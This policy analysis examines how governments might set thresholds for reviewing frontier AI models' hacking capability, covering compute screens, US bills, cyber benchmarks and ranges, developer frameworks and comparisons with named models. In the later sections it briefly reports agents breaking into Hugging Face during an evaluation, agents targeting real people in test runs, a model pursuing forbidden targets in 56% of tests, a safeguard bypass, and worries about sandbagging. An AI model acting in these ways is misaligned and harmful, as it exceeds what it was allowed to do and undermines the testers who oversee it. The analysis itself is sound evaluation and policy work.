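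Llama 3.1 405B took more than five times as much compute to train as GLM-5, but GLM-5 is far better at programming. Developers learned to get more from each operation in the 19 months between the two releases, so a fixed compute threshold can cover the older, weaker model and miss the newer one. Three techniques make this problem worse for cyber reviews.

Reinforcement learning can greatly improve a model with little extra compute. The model attempts problems, and the training program rewards the attempts that succeed. This suits hacking well because a computer can check whether an exploit worked. DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to turn the base version of DeepSeek-V3 into a reasoning model, R1, which added about 5% to the chip time used to train V3. R1 scored 80% on a set of competition mathematics problems, compared with 39% for V3. Those problems didn't test hacking, but Anthropic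 traced Mythos Preview's cyber ability to general gains of this kind, so a similar jump in hacking skill is plausible. Most compute thresholds count reinforcement learning, but 5% more compute will rarely push a model over a threshold.

Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on a stronger model's answers, is harder for the law to handle. The small model gains some of the stronger one's ability at a fraction of the cost, but its own training compute does not include the compute used to train the stronger model. New York's legislators tried to address this in the version of the RAISE Act they passed in June 2025, which covered models distilled from a frontier model if the computing cost more than $5 million.

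The third is computation at the time of use. A model can work on a problem for longer, make many attempts or run as a team of agents without adding to its training compute. Better tools, which accounted for part of Mozilla's success with Mythos Preview, do not add to it either. People who download an open-weight model can add such tools and computation without the developer knowing.

Compute is still useful as a first screen. A model trained with very little compute is unlikely to match the best models unless it learned from a much stronger one, and officials can't run a full cyber range test on every model. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) proposed in August that the American review use a public compute or capability screen and keep the tests secret. She pointed to export controls, where agencies have long published technical limits such as the bit length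 of encryption while keeping their assessment methods classified. The threshold is hard to set. A screen at 10²⁶ would miss both DeepSeek-V3 and GLM-5. One at 10²⁴ would catch both, along with many models that pose no serious threat, so it would work only if the next step were a quick and cheap test.

### What Congress might use instead

The main federal proposals keep the compute threshold and change the company test. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July, starts from the familiar 10²⁶ operations and then sorts developers by their revenue and AI spending over the previous three years:

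- A large developer has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It must publish a safety framework and pay for an annual independent audit.
- A very large developer has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion. It must also hire a federally licensed organisation to assess its risks continuously.

Below these tiers, any developer over the compute line must publish a report on each new model and disclose critical safety incidents.

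The spending test covers some open-weight developers that California's revenue test does not. Suppose an independent lab trains an open-weight model with 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, having spent $1.5 billion over three years and earned $60 million. In California it would have to file only the basic reports. Under the FRONTIER Act it would be a large developer and would also need the framework and the audit. The bill also lists releasing a model's weights as an example of a "substantial modification" that can require a new risk assessment, so a company could not simply rely on the report it wrote when the model was closed.

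The bill has one serious flaw as a way to keep up with models' hacking ability. When officials revisit the thresholds, they must consider improvements in efficiency, but they can only raise the figures. If developers keep getting more capability from each operation, the compute threshold should come down.

The FRONTIER Act does not include routine government testing before release, but its emergency power is stronger than anything in Order 14409. The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it presented an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90 unless renewed, and the developer could challenge it. No other federal official could restrict a model on those grounds. These limits address some of the complaints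 about Anthropic's treatment in June.

The bill grew out of a broader discussion draft, the Great American AI Act. The draft's binding rules covered companies that had trained the most powerful models and earned more than $500 million a year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*. Anthropic's own framework, published in June, covers companies that have very large models and either $500 million in annual AI revenue or $1 billion in annual research spending, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Anthropic later circulated a draft bill based on the framework. The investor David Sacks said this draft set the compute threshold at 10²⁵ and objected that it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, as 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*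 (2026) reported. A revenue or spending test like the one in the June framework would address much of that objection, because few start-ups earn or spend that much.

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating large developers instead of particular models. This makes sense for audits and safety plans, which concern how a company behaves across all its work. But it doesn't settle which models a cyber review should test, since a large company produces many that pose no particular danger.

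Other proposals would give the government a direct role in testing. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, would make developers submit models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to the Department of Energy before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Of the bills discussed here, it comes closest to making the American review compulsory, with a public threshold for when it applies. In September, Senate negotiators were discussing whether the Commerce Secretary should be able to send government auditors to test companies' products, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). Senator Maria Cantwell's framework of 7 October would drop the numerical threshold and cover systems capable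 of catastrophic harm, including through cyberattacks. MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* reports that it calls for continuous testing by government and independent experts. Defining coverage by capability is closer to the purpose of a cyber review, but someone must first test a model to learn whether the rule covers it.

The AI Kill Switch Act would leave out developers that only publish weights. According to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, it would apply to a system only if the training compute would cost more than $100 million at market prices and the company itself runs the system as a service and earns at least $500 million a year from it. Excluding developers that only publish weights is reasonable in a law about switching models off, but it would make little sense in a review before release, when the developer still has the only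 copy.

On 19 November, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of another bill, the SAFE AI Act. It would require safety frameworks and incident reports from frontier developers, and provide for civil penalties and emergency authority to stop dangerous models. States could adopt stronger rules. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) includes no compute or revenue threshold, and the sponsors were still asking experts for advice on the text.

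None of these proposals had become law by early December. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and Trahan was reworking the FRONTIER Act, possibly to advance it without Obernolte, according to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The original bill would block states from imposing their own rules on frontier safety reporting and audits, while the new version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. Any bill would need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto, and in September he said existing powers were adequate.

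## Thresholds set by tests of cyber capability

Order 14409 bases coverage on what a model can do, so officials need a test that scores hacking ability and must decide what score brings a model under the order. The American benchmark is classified, but Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), several companies and some academic groups publish results from their own tests. These results give a good idea of what a government benchmark could measure, and they show how much a model's score depends on the choice of test and on how testers run it.

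### From quiz questions to real software

Knowledge questions are the simplest test. The model answers a set of questions, usually with four possible answers each, and its score is the share it gets right. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a public benchmark from 2024, has nearly 2,000 such questions on cybersecurity. They are easy to run and mark, so a low score could be a quick way to rule out dangerous capability. A high score is much weaker evidence of capability, because a model may be able to explain a buffer overflow without being able to find one in a large program and exploit it.

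In a capture-the-flag puzzle, the model gets hacking tools and a small, deliberately vulnerable system with a piece of text, the flag, hidden inside. The model runs commands, reads the results and tries again until it finds the flag or runs out of budget. A computer checks the answer, and the score is the share of attempts that succeed. AISI has 96 narrow tasks of this general kind and uses 70 of them for comparisons with older models. It sorts the 70 by the human experience they normally require:

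- 18 need a technical background but little knowledge of security.
- 25 need one to three years of security experience.
- 19 need three to ten years.
- 8 need more than ten years.

No model could complete the expert tasks before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview completed them in 73% of its attempts. OpenAI's models improved similarly on a capture-the-flag test, from 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max three months later, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025).

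These puzzles test skills separately, and every puzzle has a solution. A real attacker has to choose a target, combine many steps and recover when one fails. *CyScenarioBench*, by Irregular, a company that tests models for hacking ability, explains that a model may do well at writing code or analysing a network and still fail to put such tasks in order or repair its own mistakes.

Tests on real code come closer to what an attacker does. In ExploitBench, the model must build working exploits for known vulnerabilities. FrontierCyber, another of the company's tests, uses current off-the-shelf software and hardware. The testers don't plant a flaw or tell the model how to attack. They give it a goal they can verify, such as running code on the target, and it may have to discover a new vulnerability to reach it.

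Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of FrontierCyber's 226 challenges, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Irregular had sorted the challenges by predicted difficulty, but the predictions were poor. Astra solved 30% of the medium challenges and 39% of the hard ones, and Sol did slightly better on hard challenges than on easy ones. Neither model solved any in the top "Elite" group. A government that set its threshold at "solves hard challenges" would therefore be relying on labels that don't match how difficult the challenges are for models.

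Test results also depend on the exact conditions. One of Astra's successes was an exploit for a common browser's JavaScript engine, the part that runs code from websites. The testers had switched off the browser's content sandbox, which a real attacker would have needed a second exploit to escape. Real targets also change when their makers patch them, so scores from different months are hard to compare unless the testers keep the old versions.

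A count of discovered flaws is even harder to use as a threshold. OpenAI said its GPT-6 Cyber model, released to selected customers in November, helped develop working exploits for 948 Linux kernel vulnerabilities, 588 of them previously unknown, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating*. The total is alarming, but it depends on how long OpenAI searched and how much it spent, as well as on the model.

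Scores from different exploit tests are not interchangeable. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench and 38% on FrontierCyber. The Insider's *OpenAI выпустила ИИ-модель для кибербезопасности GPT-6 Cyber* reports a score of 42.4% on ExploitGym. A rule covering any model that scores above 50% would apply to Astra if it used ExploitBench, but not if it used either of the other two tests.

### The Last Ones

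Cyber ranges are the hardest of the common tests because the model has to carry out a whole attack. AISI's range The Last Ones simulates a company network with about 20 machines in four sections. The model starts with access to the network and has to steal data from a protected internal database. It must map the network, exploit flaws, steal login details, move from machine to machine and figure out how unfamiliar programs work. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

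The attack has 32 steps, which fall into nine milestones according to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026). The model chooses each command after reading the result of the last one, and it has the tools of Kali Linux, an operating system made for security testing. AISI allows up to 100 million tokens per attempt. It records how many steps the model completes and whether it reaches the end.

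In April 2026, Mythos Preview finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16 steps and never finished the attack. AISI then received a later version of Mythos Preview. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that this version finished the attack in 6 of 10 attempts, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished it in 3 of 10.

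The newer checkpoint was also the first model to complete AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. That range involves operational technology, the computers that control industrial equipment. The April version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the office part of the network, so its failure showed little about its ability to attack industrial systems.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* added results for open-weight models in July. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then stalled at about the same point as the older Opus 4.5. AISI could not tell from this whether GLM-5.2 lacked the hacking skill for the next step or struggled to sustain a long plan.

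The AISI ranges have no active defenders and do not penalise a model for setting off an alarm, and both attacks begin after someone has gained access to the network. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* argues that cyber tests should include active defenders, and AISI plans to add them. Irregular's results suggest that this could change models' scores considerably. On Irregular's short, self-contained tasks, Astra had a perfect average in attacking simulated networks and in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, but it scored only 52% on evasion, against 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A model can evidently become much better at breaking into systems without becoming better at avoiding detection, and the AISI ranges would not show this.

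### What ten attempts can show

Ten attempts are enough to show that a model can complete a cyber range, but they give only a rough idea of how often it will do so. A 95% confidence interval is the usual way to express this uncertainty, and here it contains all the true success rates reasonably compatible with the result.

For 3 successes in 10, the bottom of the interval is the rate at which a model would get 3 or more successes only 2.5% of the time. That rate is about 7%. The top is the rate at which it would get 3 or fewer only 2.5% of the time, or about 65%. The same calculation gives these intervals for AISI's results:

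| Model | Complete attacks in 10 attempts | Compatible true success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 0% to 31% |
| Mythos Preview, April version | 3 | 7% to 65% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 | 7% to 65% |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 | 26% to 88% |

The intervals for the two versions of Mythos Preview overlap a great deal. If both had a true success rate of 45%, chance alone would produce a gap of three or more successes about a quarter of the time. The newer version is probably better, because it also finished Cooling Tower, but the results on The Last Ones alone are not enough to establish that.

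Suppose a government covered any model that completes the range in at least half of ten attempts. A model with a true success rate of 40% would meet that threshold 37% of the time, and a model with a true rate of 60% would miss it 17% of the time. With 100 attempts, each kind of error would happen less than 3% of the time. If one complete attack were enough for a model to be covered, the outcome would still depend on how many attempts the testers made. A model with a true rate of 10% has a 41% chance of at least one success in five attempts and a 65% chance in ten.

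More attempts would not cost a government much. AISI estimated that a full 100-million-token run with Opus 4.5 or 4.6 cost roughly $85, so 100 runs would cost about $8,500. Even at several times that price, the computing would cost much less than the staff who build the range. But extra runs only make the estimate more precise for that one network, and they provide little information about networks with different software or better defences. A government would do better to spread its attempts over several ranges.

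The calculation also assumes that attempts don't affect each other. RAND observed one model using progress another model had already made on the same target, so testers have to restore the range completely between runs. Otherwise, later attempts will look more impressive than they are.

The danger a model poses depends on how many attempts an attacker gets, as well as on the model's success rate. A model that succeeds 30% of the time would have an 83% chance of at least one success in five independent attempts. An attacker could make that many attempts on a network that nobody is watching, but defenders who shut out an intruder after the first failure would keep the chance at 30%.

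### The levels developers use

Developers have their own thresholds for when a model needs stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels for cybersecurity. A model reaches "High" if it removes bottlenecks that limit the scale of attacks. It could do this by automating either whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets or the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities useful in real operations. OpenAI must have strong safeguards against misuse before releasing such a model.

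A model reaches "Critical" if it meets either of two conditions:

- With tools but no human help, it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and build working exploits for them.
- Given only a broad goal, it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish.

At this level OpenAI must have adequate safeguards even during development, and must halt further development until it has specified what they are.

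Neither level comes with a test score. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post on the 2025 version, called the wording for High vague and the bar for Critical extremely high, and pointed out that a model could greatly strengthen human hackers before it automated their work. OpenAI later gave a more concrete reading of High that partly addresses these criticisms. It includes models that meaningfully assist people with complex, stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial systems, and models that can build remote exploits for unknown flaws in well-defended systems.

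OpenAI first treated a model as High in cyber capability in February 2026. On 7 August, it announced that it could not rule out Critical for Astra, and on 1 September it placed the model at that level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) sets out the evidence. Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, but this was not very informative because the model might have seen the vulnerabilities or their solutions during training. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google Chrome. On this test, Astra ran its own code on the target far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol while generating much less text. It also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

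Experts then examined Astra's attacks on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. In the browser, the model combined previously unknown flaws into an attack that escaped the sandbox and ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. In the operating system, it started with an ordinary user's account and gained complete control.

This is strong evidence of an unusually capable model, but it doesn't obviously meet the definition of Critical, which requires exploits in "many" hardened critical systems without human intervention. OpenAI's announcement describes one browser and one operating system, and doesn't specify how much the experts helped. Irregular, which tested Astra in cooperation with OpenAI, found that its capabilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". The two findings may be compatible, since the testers used different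 targets and may have meant different things by "hardened". OpenAI was right to be cautious when deciding on its own safeguards, but a government would find the same decision harder to defend against an unwilling developer.

Despite the designation, OpenAI released Astra on 3 September after delaying parts of its development and release, strengthening the safeguards and judging them sufficient, as OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes. The company initially limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) had reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework. OpenAI can change its levels whenever it likes, so a government that adopted them as its threshold would let a developer decide which models the government reviews.

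Other developers set their thresholds differently. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has a single cyber level, for a model that helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale. The company also sets a lower alert threshold, so that a model gets closer study before it reaches that level. The 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had no formal cyber threshold and listed cyber operations as an ability that needed more investigation. When Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview in April 2026, it cited what its testers had seen the model do. Governments therefore have no common industry standard to adopt, although an alert threshold like Google DeepMind's would be useful for any test with a wide margin of error.

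### What moves a score

A threshold must also specify testing conditions, because the same model can fall above or below it depending on how testers set up the test. The computing budget has a particularly large effect. AISI normally limits its narrow tasks to 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare new models with old ones. Without that limit, the newest models succeed so often that AISI can no longer estimate the length of the tasks they can handle. GPT-5.5 reliably solved five of the six longest tasks within the limit, and solved the sixth on every attempt when AISI removed the limit.

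Recent models gain more than older ones from a higher token limit, so a low limit understates the hacking ability of the very models a review is meant to catch. Mythos Preview was still making progress on the cyber range at 100 million tokens, and a well-funded attacker could use more. Testers can't try every possible limit, but they should at least check whether the score is still rising when the model reaches the one they set.

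A model's score also depends on the hints and tools it is given. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) describes an openly published set of cyber ranges on which researchers tested six AI systems. The best, GPT-5.5 running in OpenAI's Codex programming tool, solved 16.1% of the tasks that involved breaking into web applications, and 33% when given more concrete hints. On tasks that began inside a network, hints raised its score from 31.7% to 46.3%. The hints represent an attacker who already knows something about the target. A test without them is closer to measuring what the model can do for a beginner, and officials have to decide which attacker worries them more.

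Safeguards can hide most of a model's ability. When OpenAI tried to trick its models into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% of the requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. A test of the ordinary public version could therefore make Astra look much weaker than it is, and OpenAI's published exploit results come from a version with more permissive access. Testers need the developer to switch the safeguards off, as developers have done for AISI. The trigger should use the score without safeguards, because the withdrawal of Fable 5 showed how quickly someone can find a way around them. Results with safeguards on are useful later, when officials and the developer discuss how to release a closed model.

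Officials also have to test the right version. AISI received the stronger checkpoint of Mythos Preview only after publishing its results for the weaker one. De Mooy wants any trigger to include a way of detecting important changes after the main training run. Without one, a developer could submit an early version in good faith and then release a considerably more capable version.

A model might also hold back when it recognises a test, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's framework requires either a test method that overcomes this problem or a cautious upper estimate of what the model could have scored. The Insider, citing The Verge, reported that OpenAI still worried in November that a model might recognise an evaluation and change its behaviour, and was trying to make test conditions more realistic.

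Cheating has the opposite effect, because a model that steals the answers gets credit for exploits it never developed. After its agents broke into Hugging Face during an ExploitGym evaluation, OpenAI built tests that combined very difficult tasks with tempting but forbidden targets. GPT-5.6 Sol, run without its production safeguards, went after those targets in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. Astra's result is reassuring only if the model did not detect what the tests were for. Testers therefore need to read the record of what a model did as well as its final score.

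Testers also need to check their own tasks. AISI's *Incident Report* covers an August disclosure that agents had targeted real people and organisations in 10 of 122 test runs. It found that faulty instructions had sometimes made it appear to the model that the task had no permitted solution. A model that fails such a task may be able to solve the version the testers intended.

Finally, once nearly every new model scores close to 100% on a test, the test is saturated and no longer separates capable models from exceptional ones. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* reports that many benchmarks for individual cyber tasks are starting to saturate, which is one reason the company has moved towards scoring whole attack scenarios. A saturated test can still show that a model is above a fixed threshold that triggers a review, but eventually almost every serious model will be above it, including many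 that add little to what attackers can already download. Officials would then need to raise the threshold or replace the test.

### A secret benchmark or a published one

There are good reasons to classify the tasks in a government benchmark. IBM reported that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, argued that the government has knowledge of threats and access to classified systems that companies lack. A benchmark built on that knowledge could be more realistic than any public one, and publishing it might reveal useful methods or unpatched flaws to attackers. Secrecy also keeps the answers out of training data, where they can make scores unreliable. OpenAI had to build a new private test before it could put much weight on Astra's ExploitBench result.

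When a benchmark score triggers a review, training a model on the answers would only raise its score and make a review more likely. Officials should worry more about a developer that wants to stay below the threshold. It could remove a narrow skill that the benchmark measures, or test its model with little computing power and truthfully report the low score. Keeping the tasks secret makes it harder to target the right skill. Getting a low score by limiting computing power is harder if government staff run the test themselves with enough of it.

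Secrecy creates problems for developers who want to comply. The law firm Wilson Sonsini pointed out in WSGR Data Advisor that the order does not define "advanced cyber capabilities" and sets no deadline for officials to answer a developer's question about coverage.

AISI publishes the number of attempts, the token budget and the main weaknesses of its ranges, so anyone can do the calculation in the table above and see how uncertain the results are. But nobody outside the American process can check how many attempts its threshold is based on. De Mooy adds that, days after Trump signed the order, the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models.

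She proposes a public threshold and secret tests so that developers can predict, before training ends, whether a review will cover their model. She also wants officials to publish the types of capability that count and the standard of evidence. This division is right in principle, because companies need to know the rule and can know it without seeing the test questions.

De Mooy's comparison with export controls on encryption is imperfect because engineers choose the length of an encryption key but not a model's hacking score. A company can compare a planned encryption product with a published limit, such as the 56 bits in American export rules, before building anything. An AI developer discovers a model's score by testing it, often late in training, and a published pass mark of 60% doesn't help a company that hasn't seen the test. Her demand for certainty before training ends is therefore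 realistic for a compute screen but not for a capability test.

A government could get most of the benefit by publishing a description of the test along with the number. The threshold might cover any model that can complete an attack on an undefended network of about 20 machines in at least half of 100 attempts, using 100 million tokens per attempt and with safeguards off. Developers could use an open range such as AgentCyberRange to estimate where their models stand, while officials kept a secret range of similar difficulty for the decision. The two scores would never match exactly, but a company well below the threshold could plan its release with some confidence, and one close to it could ask the government for a determination, as the order already allows.

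## Thresholds set by comparison with a named model

A score on a secret benchmark means little to most people, but by the summer of 2026 companies, ministers and journalists all had some idea of what Claude Mythos could do. American officials used this familiarity in June, before the classified benchmark existed, when they justified restricting a new model by likening it to Mythos.

No published American rule makes Mythos the threshold. According to Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity*, Order 14409 doesn't name Mythos and uses the benchmark to determine which models are covered, with the NSA's director making the final decision. Comparisons with Mythos appear instead in officials' remarks, press descriptions of the unpublished framework, and orders against particular products. A European code of practice and an American export rule from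 January 2025 also compare models. Because both texts are public, they are the best guide to what a careful definition has to specify.

### "Mythos-like" and "on par"

The White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 because the model would have "Mythos-like" capability, according to an Axios report that Business Standard summarised. A source told CNN that OpenAI and the administration both viewed the model as "on par" with Mythos (Gold, *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*). Neither phrase came with a test, score or margin.

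It isn't clear which Mythos the officials meant. Business Standard explains the phrase by pointing to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic unveiled in April. Gold's report mentions only Mythos 5, which Anthropic had just pulled. The two were released two months apart. The ambiguity did little harm in a request to one company, which could ask officials what they meant, but it would matter a great deal in a rule that other developers had to apply to themselves.

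The comparison with Mythos was a reason to delay GPT-5.6's wider release for closer testing. Business Standard also reports that Commerce Secretary Lutnick discussed the model with Altman and wanted the relevant agencies to test and approve it before that release. The restriction ended within about two weeks, without producing a public definition of the phrase.

### "State of the art"

The August framework reportedly compares models with the state of the art without naming a particular model. Ramkumar (2026), in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, reported for The Wall Street Journal that it covers closed American models with state-of-the-art capabilities in cybersecurity and hacking, judged by performance benchmarks. Axios' sources had described a slightly broader standard, state-of-the-art capabilities that pose national security risks. A model that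 led the field in biology but not in hacking might qualify under Axios' wording but would not under Ramkumar's.

"State of the art" means a comparison with whichever model is best at the time. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the similar term "frontier" a "moving relative benchmark". The EU's AI Act similarly defines high-impact capabilities, the basis for its notion of systemic risk, as those that "match or exceed" what the most advanced general-purpose models can do. The chairs who drafted the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice treated this comparison as the core of the definition. In a statement in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, they said they had assumed only about 5 to 15 companies would have systemic-risk duties. They also worried that the Act's compute threshold, which applied to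 a handful of models when the law passed, would soon stop fitting that definition.

The American phrase does not specify which cyber ability counts, and a model might be the best at finding flaws but not at carrying out a whole attack. It also leaves open whether the comparison includes models that companies are still using only internally, and whether a model close behind the leader counts. Ramkumar's sources expected the White House and the developers to interpret the phrase differently.

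Companies just behind the leaders have the most at stake. Ramkumar's sources thought OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would have to work with the administration, while Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceX "might not have to". The Center for American Progress is less clear about which companies are at the frontier. It gives the same three companies a clear lead, but also counts Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft among the developers of frontier models. Yet it defines a frontier model as one that matches or exceeds today's most advanced models, which a company that clearly trails cannot produce. Someone could use the Center's analysis to argue either way about Meta, and the Center doesn't mention SpaceX's models in it.

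Meta attended the August briefing, but so did Nvidia, whose open-weight models are exempt, so Meta's presence doesn't settle the matter. Ramkumar's sources are probably right on the plain meaning of the words, because a model less capable than the best one is not state of the art. But under that reading, a closed model more capable than Mythos Preview could go unreviewed because a competitor had released something better.

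### Orders that name a product

An official who names a product avoids the problem of comparison. The Commerce Department's letter of 12 June restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to deal quickly with a reported failure of safeguards, and Anthropic had no doubt about which models to switch off. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* objected that the decision rested on no formal testing process and no agreed threshold for what makes a model too dangerous. Without such a threshold, other developers can't tell from a product name which feature was unacceptable, so they can't work out whether their own models have it.

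A model's name is also an unreliable way to track changes to the product. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 in June, added a classifier to its safeguards, and restored it in July under the same name. If the bypass was the danger, that change mattered a lot. A company can also give a new name to a model that has barely changed.

Commerce had no general category for such models when it wrote the letter. According to a Harvard Law Review blog essay, a Biden-era rule would have put model weights on the export control list, but the department's Bureau of Industry and Security rescinded it in May 2025. That rule contained the most detailed comparison between models that an American agency has published.

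### The best model anyone can download

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) added the weights of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations to the export control list, under the code ECCN 4E091. A company would have needed a licence to send these weights abroad unless it was from the United States or one of 18 partner countries and met security conditions.

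The entry excluded every open-weight model. It also spared some closed ones by comparing them with the best open-weight model in existence. The official summary described these as closed models "less powerful" than the best open one. The binding text used a more roundabout method:

- Take the most advanced published model, judged by "an aggregate of widely used benchmarks".
- Work out how many operations a developer would need to train an equally capable model using the most efficient published methods.
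- Exempt any closed model trained with fewer operations than that.

The bureau reasoned that anyone with bad intentions could download the best open-weight model, so they would have no incentive to steal a weaker closed one. This is an argument from marginal risk, the harm that a release adds beyond what existing models allow. It gives a government a reason to stop guarding a closed model once people can download one that is just as good.

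Suppose a developer would need 3 × 10²⁶ operations to match the best open-weight model. A closed model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ would be above the rule's basic threshold of 10²⁶ but would not need a licence. In January 2025, this exclusion exempted no models, because the bureau knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and closed models below that figure were already outside the entry. The clause was meant for the future, and ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* describes it as letting the threshold "float upwards" as developers published better models. To give companies certainty, the rule did not allow later improvements in efficiency to lower the threshold.

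The conversion from capability to computation was the weak point. The bureau observed that closed developers had private techniques that produced more capable models with the same computing power. In the example, a company with such techniques could use 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train a model that was better than the best open-weight one. The exclusion would still apply, even though this was the kind of model the bureau wanted to guard. The comparison also did not measure hacking ability, because a general set of benchmarks could rank two models equally when one was much better at writing exploits.

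The rule treated distillation more carefully than most compute thresholds do. If more than a tenth of a model's training operations used unpublished data from a single other model, the developer had to count the operations spent generating that data. If the other model was closed, the developer also had to count the operations spent training it.

The rule was looser for people who built on open-weight models. They could train a downloaded model further and keep the result private without a licence, as long as the extra training used no more than 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or a quarter of the number needed to match the best published model, whichever was higher. That limit was far above what DeepSeek needed to turn V3 into R1.

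Companies could classify their own models using government guidance or ask the bureau to do it. ArentFox Schiff suggested that companies might find it difficult to compare their closed models with a published one. This was never tested, because the bureau withdrew the rule in the month companies were due to start complying. The administration promised a replacement, but its form was still unclear when the law firm Jenner & Block wrote *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*.

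If 4E091 had survived, it would not have given Commerce an easy way to do what it did to Anthropic in June 2026. The rule controlled where companies sent and stored weights. It put no new limits on foreigners who used a model through its developer's service, which is how nearly all of Anthropic's customers used Fable 5.

### The European safe reference model

The EU's voluntary code lets a developer avoid certain duties by comparing its new model with an existing one. Its safety chapter, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), has the categories "safe reference model" and "similarly safe or safer model". If a new model is similarly safe to a reference model, or safer, the developer does not have to publish a summary of its risk report. If all of the developer's models qualify, it does not have to publish a summary of its overall safety framework either.

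The most valuable exemption is from outside testing. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), developers that sign the code must normally use qualified independent evaluators. They can skip this if the model is comparably safe to one that has already been through the process, or if they cannot find suitable evaluators after reasonable efforts.

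A talk on the code, *The EU Code of Practice*, uses the example of a company that trains Opus, Sonnet and Haiku together and plans to release all three. (These are Anthropic's names for its large, medium and small models.) If the company can demonstrate that Opus is safe and gives Sonnet similar protections, it can rely on the work it did for Opus. This seems sensible, because fully evaluating all three closely related models would take up the time of evaluators who could be looking at something new.

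The comparison works because the company knows both models well. According to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on Kris Yotam's wiki, it depends partly on benchmark results, and a developer can usually get the necessary information only about its own models. The code allows private as well as public information about a similar model, so one company could in principle share its records with another, but competitors have little reason to do that.

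The code also rightly puts the burden of proof on the developer, which must show that the models are alike to get the exemption. In a review triggered by likeness to Mythos, the developer would instead want to show a difference, because that would spare it a delay of up to 30 days. A government therefore can't simply copy the European arrangement and let developers make the comparison.

The code's use of the word "model" is worth copying. When the code compares models, the word means a single version. Elsewhere it can mean all the versions that together create a risk, including those with few or no safeguards. The code evidently makes this distinction because one product name can cover several quite different versions.

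### What "as capable as Mythos" leaves out

By the summer of 2026, "Mythos" could mean the checkpoint of Mythos Preview that Britain's AI Security Institute tested in April, the later checkpoint that completed twice as many attacks, or Mythos 5. Fable 5 is Mythos 5 with stronger safeguards, so a rival's model that writes as many exploits as Fable 5 does for an ordinary user may have matched only what the safeguards allow. A useful comparison has to specify the checkpoint and whether the safeguards are on.

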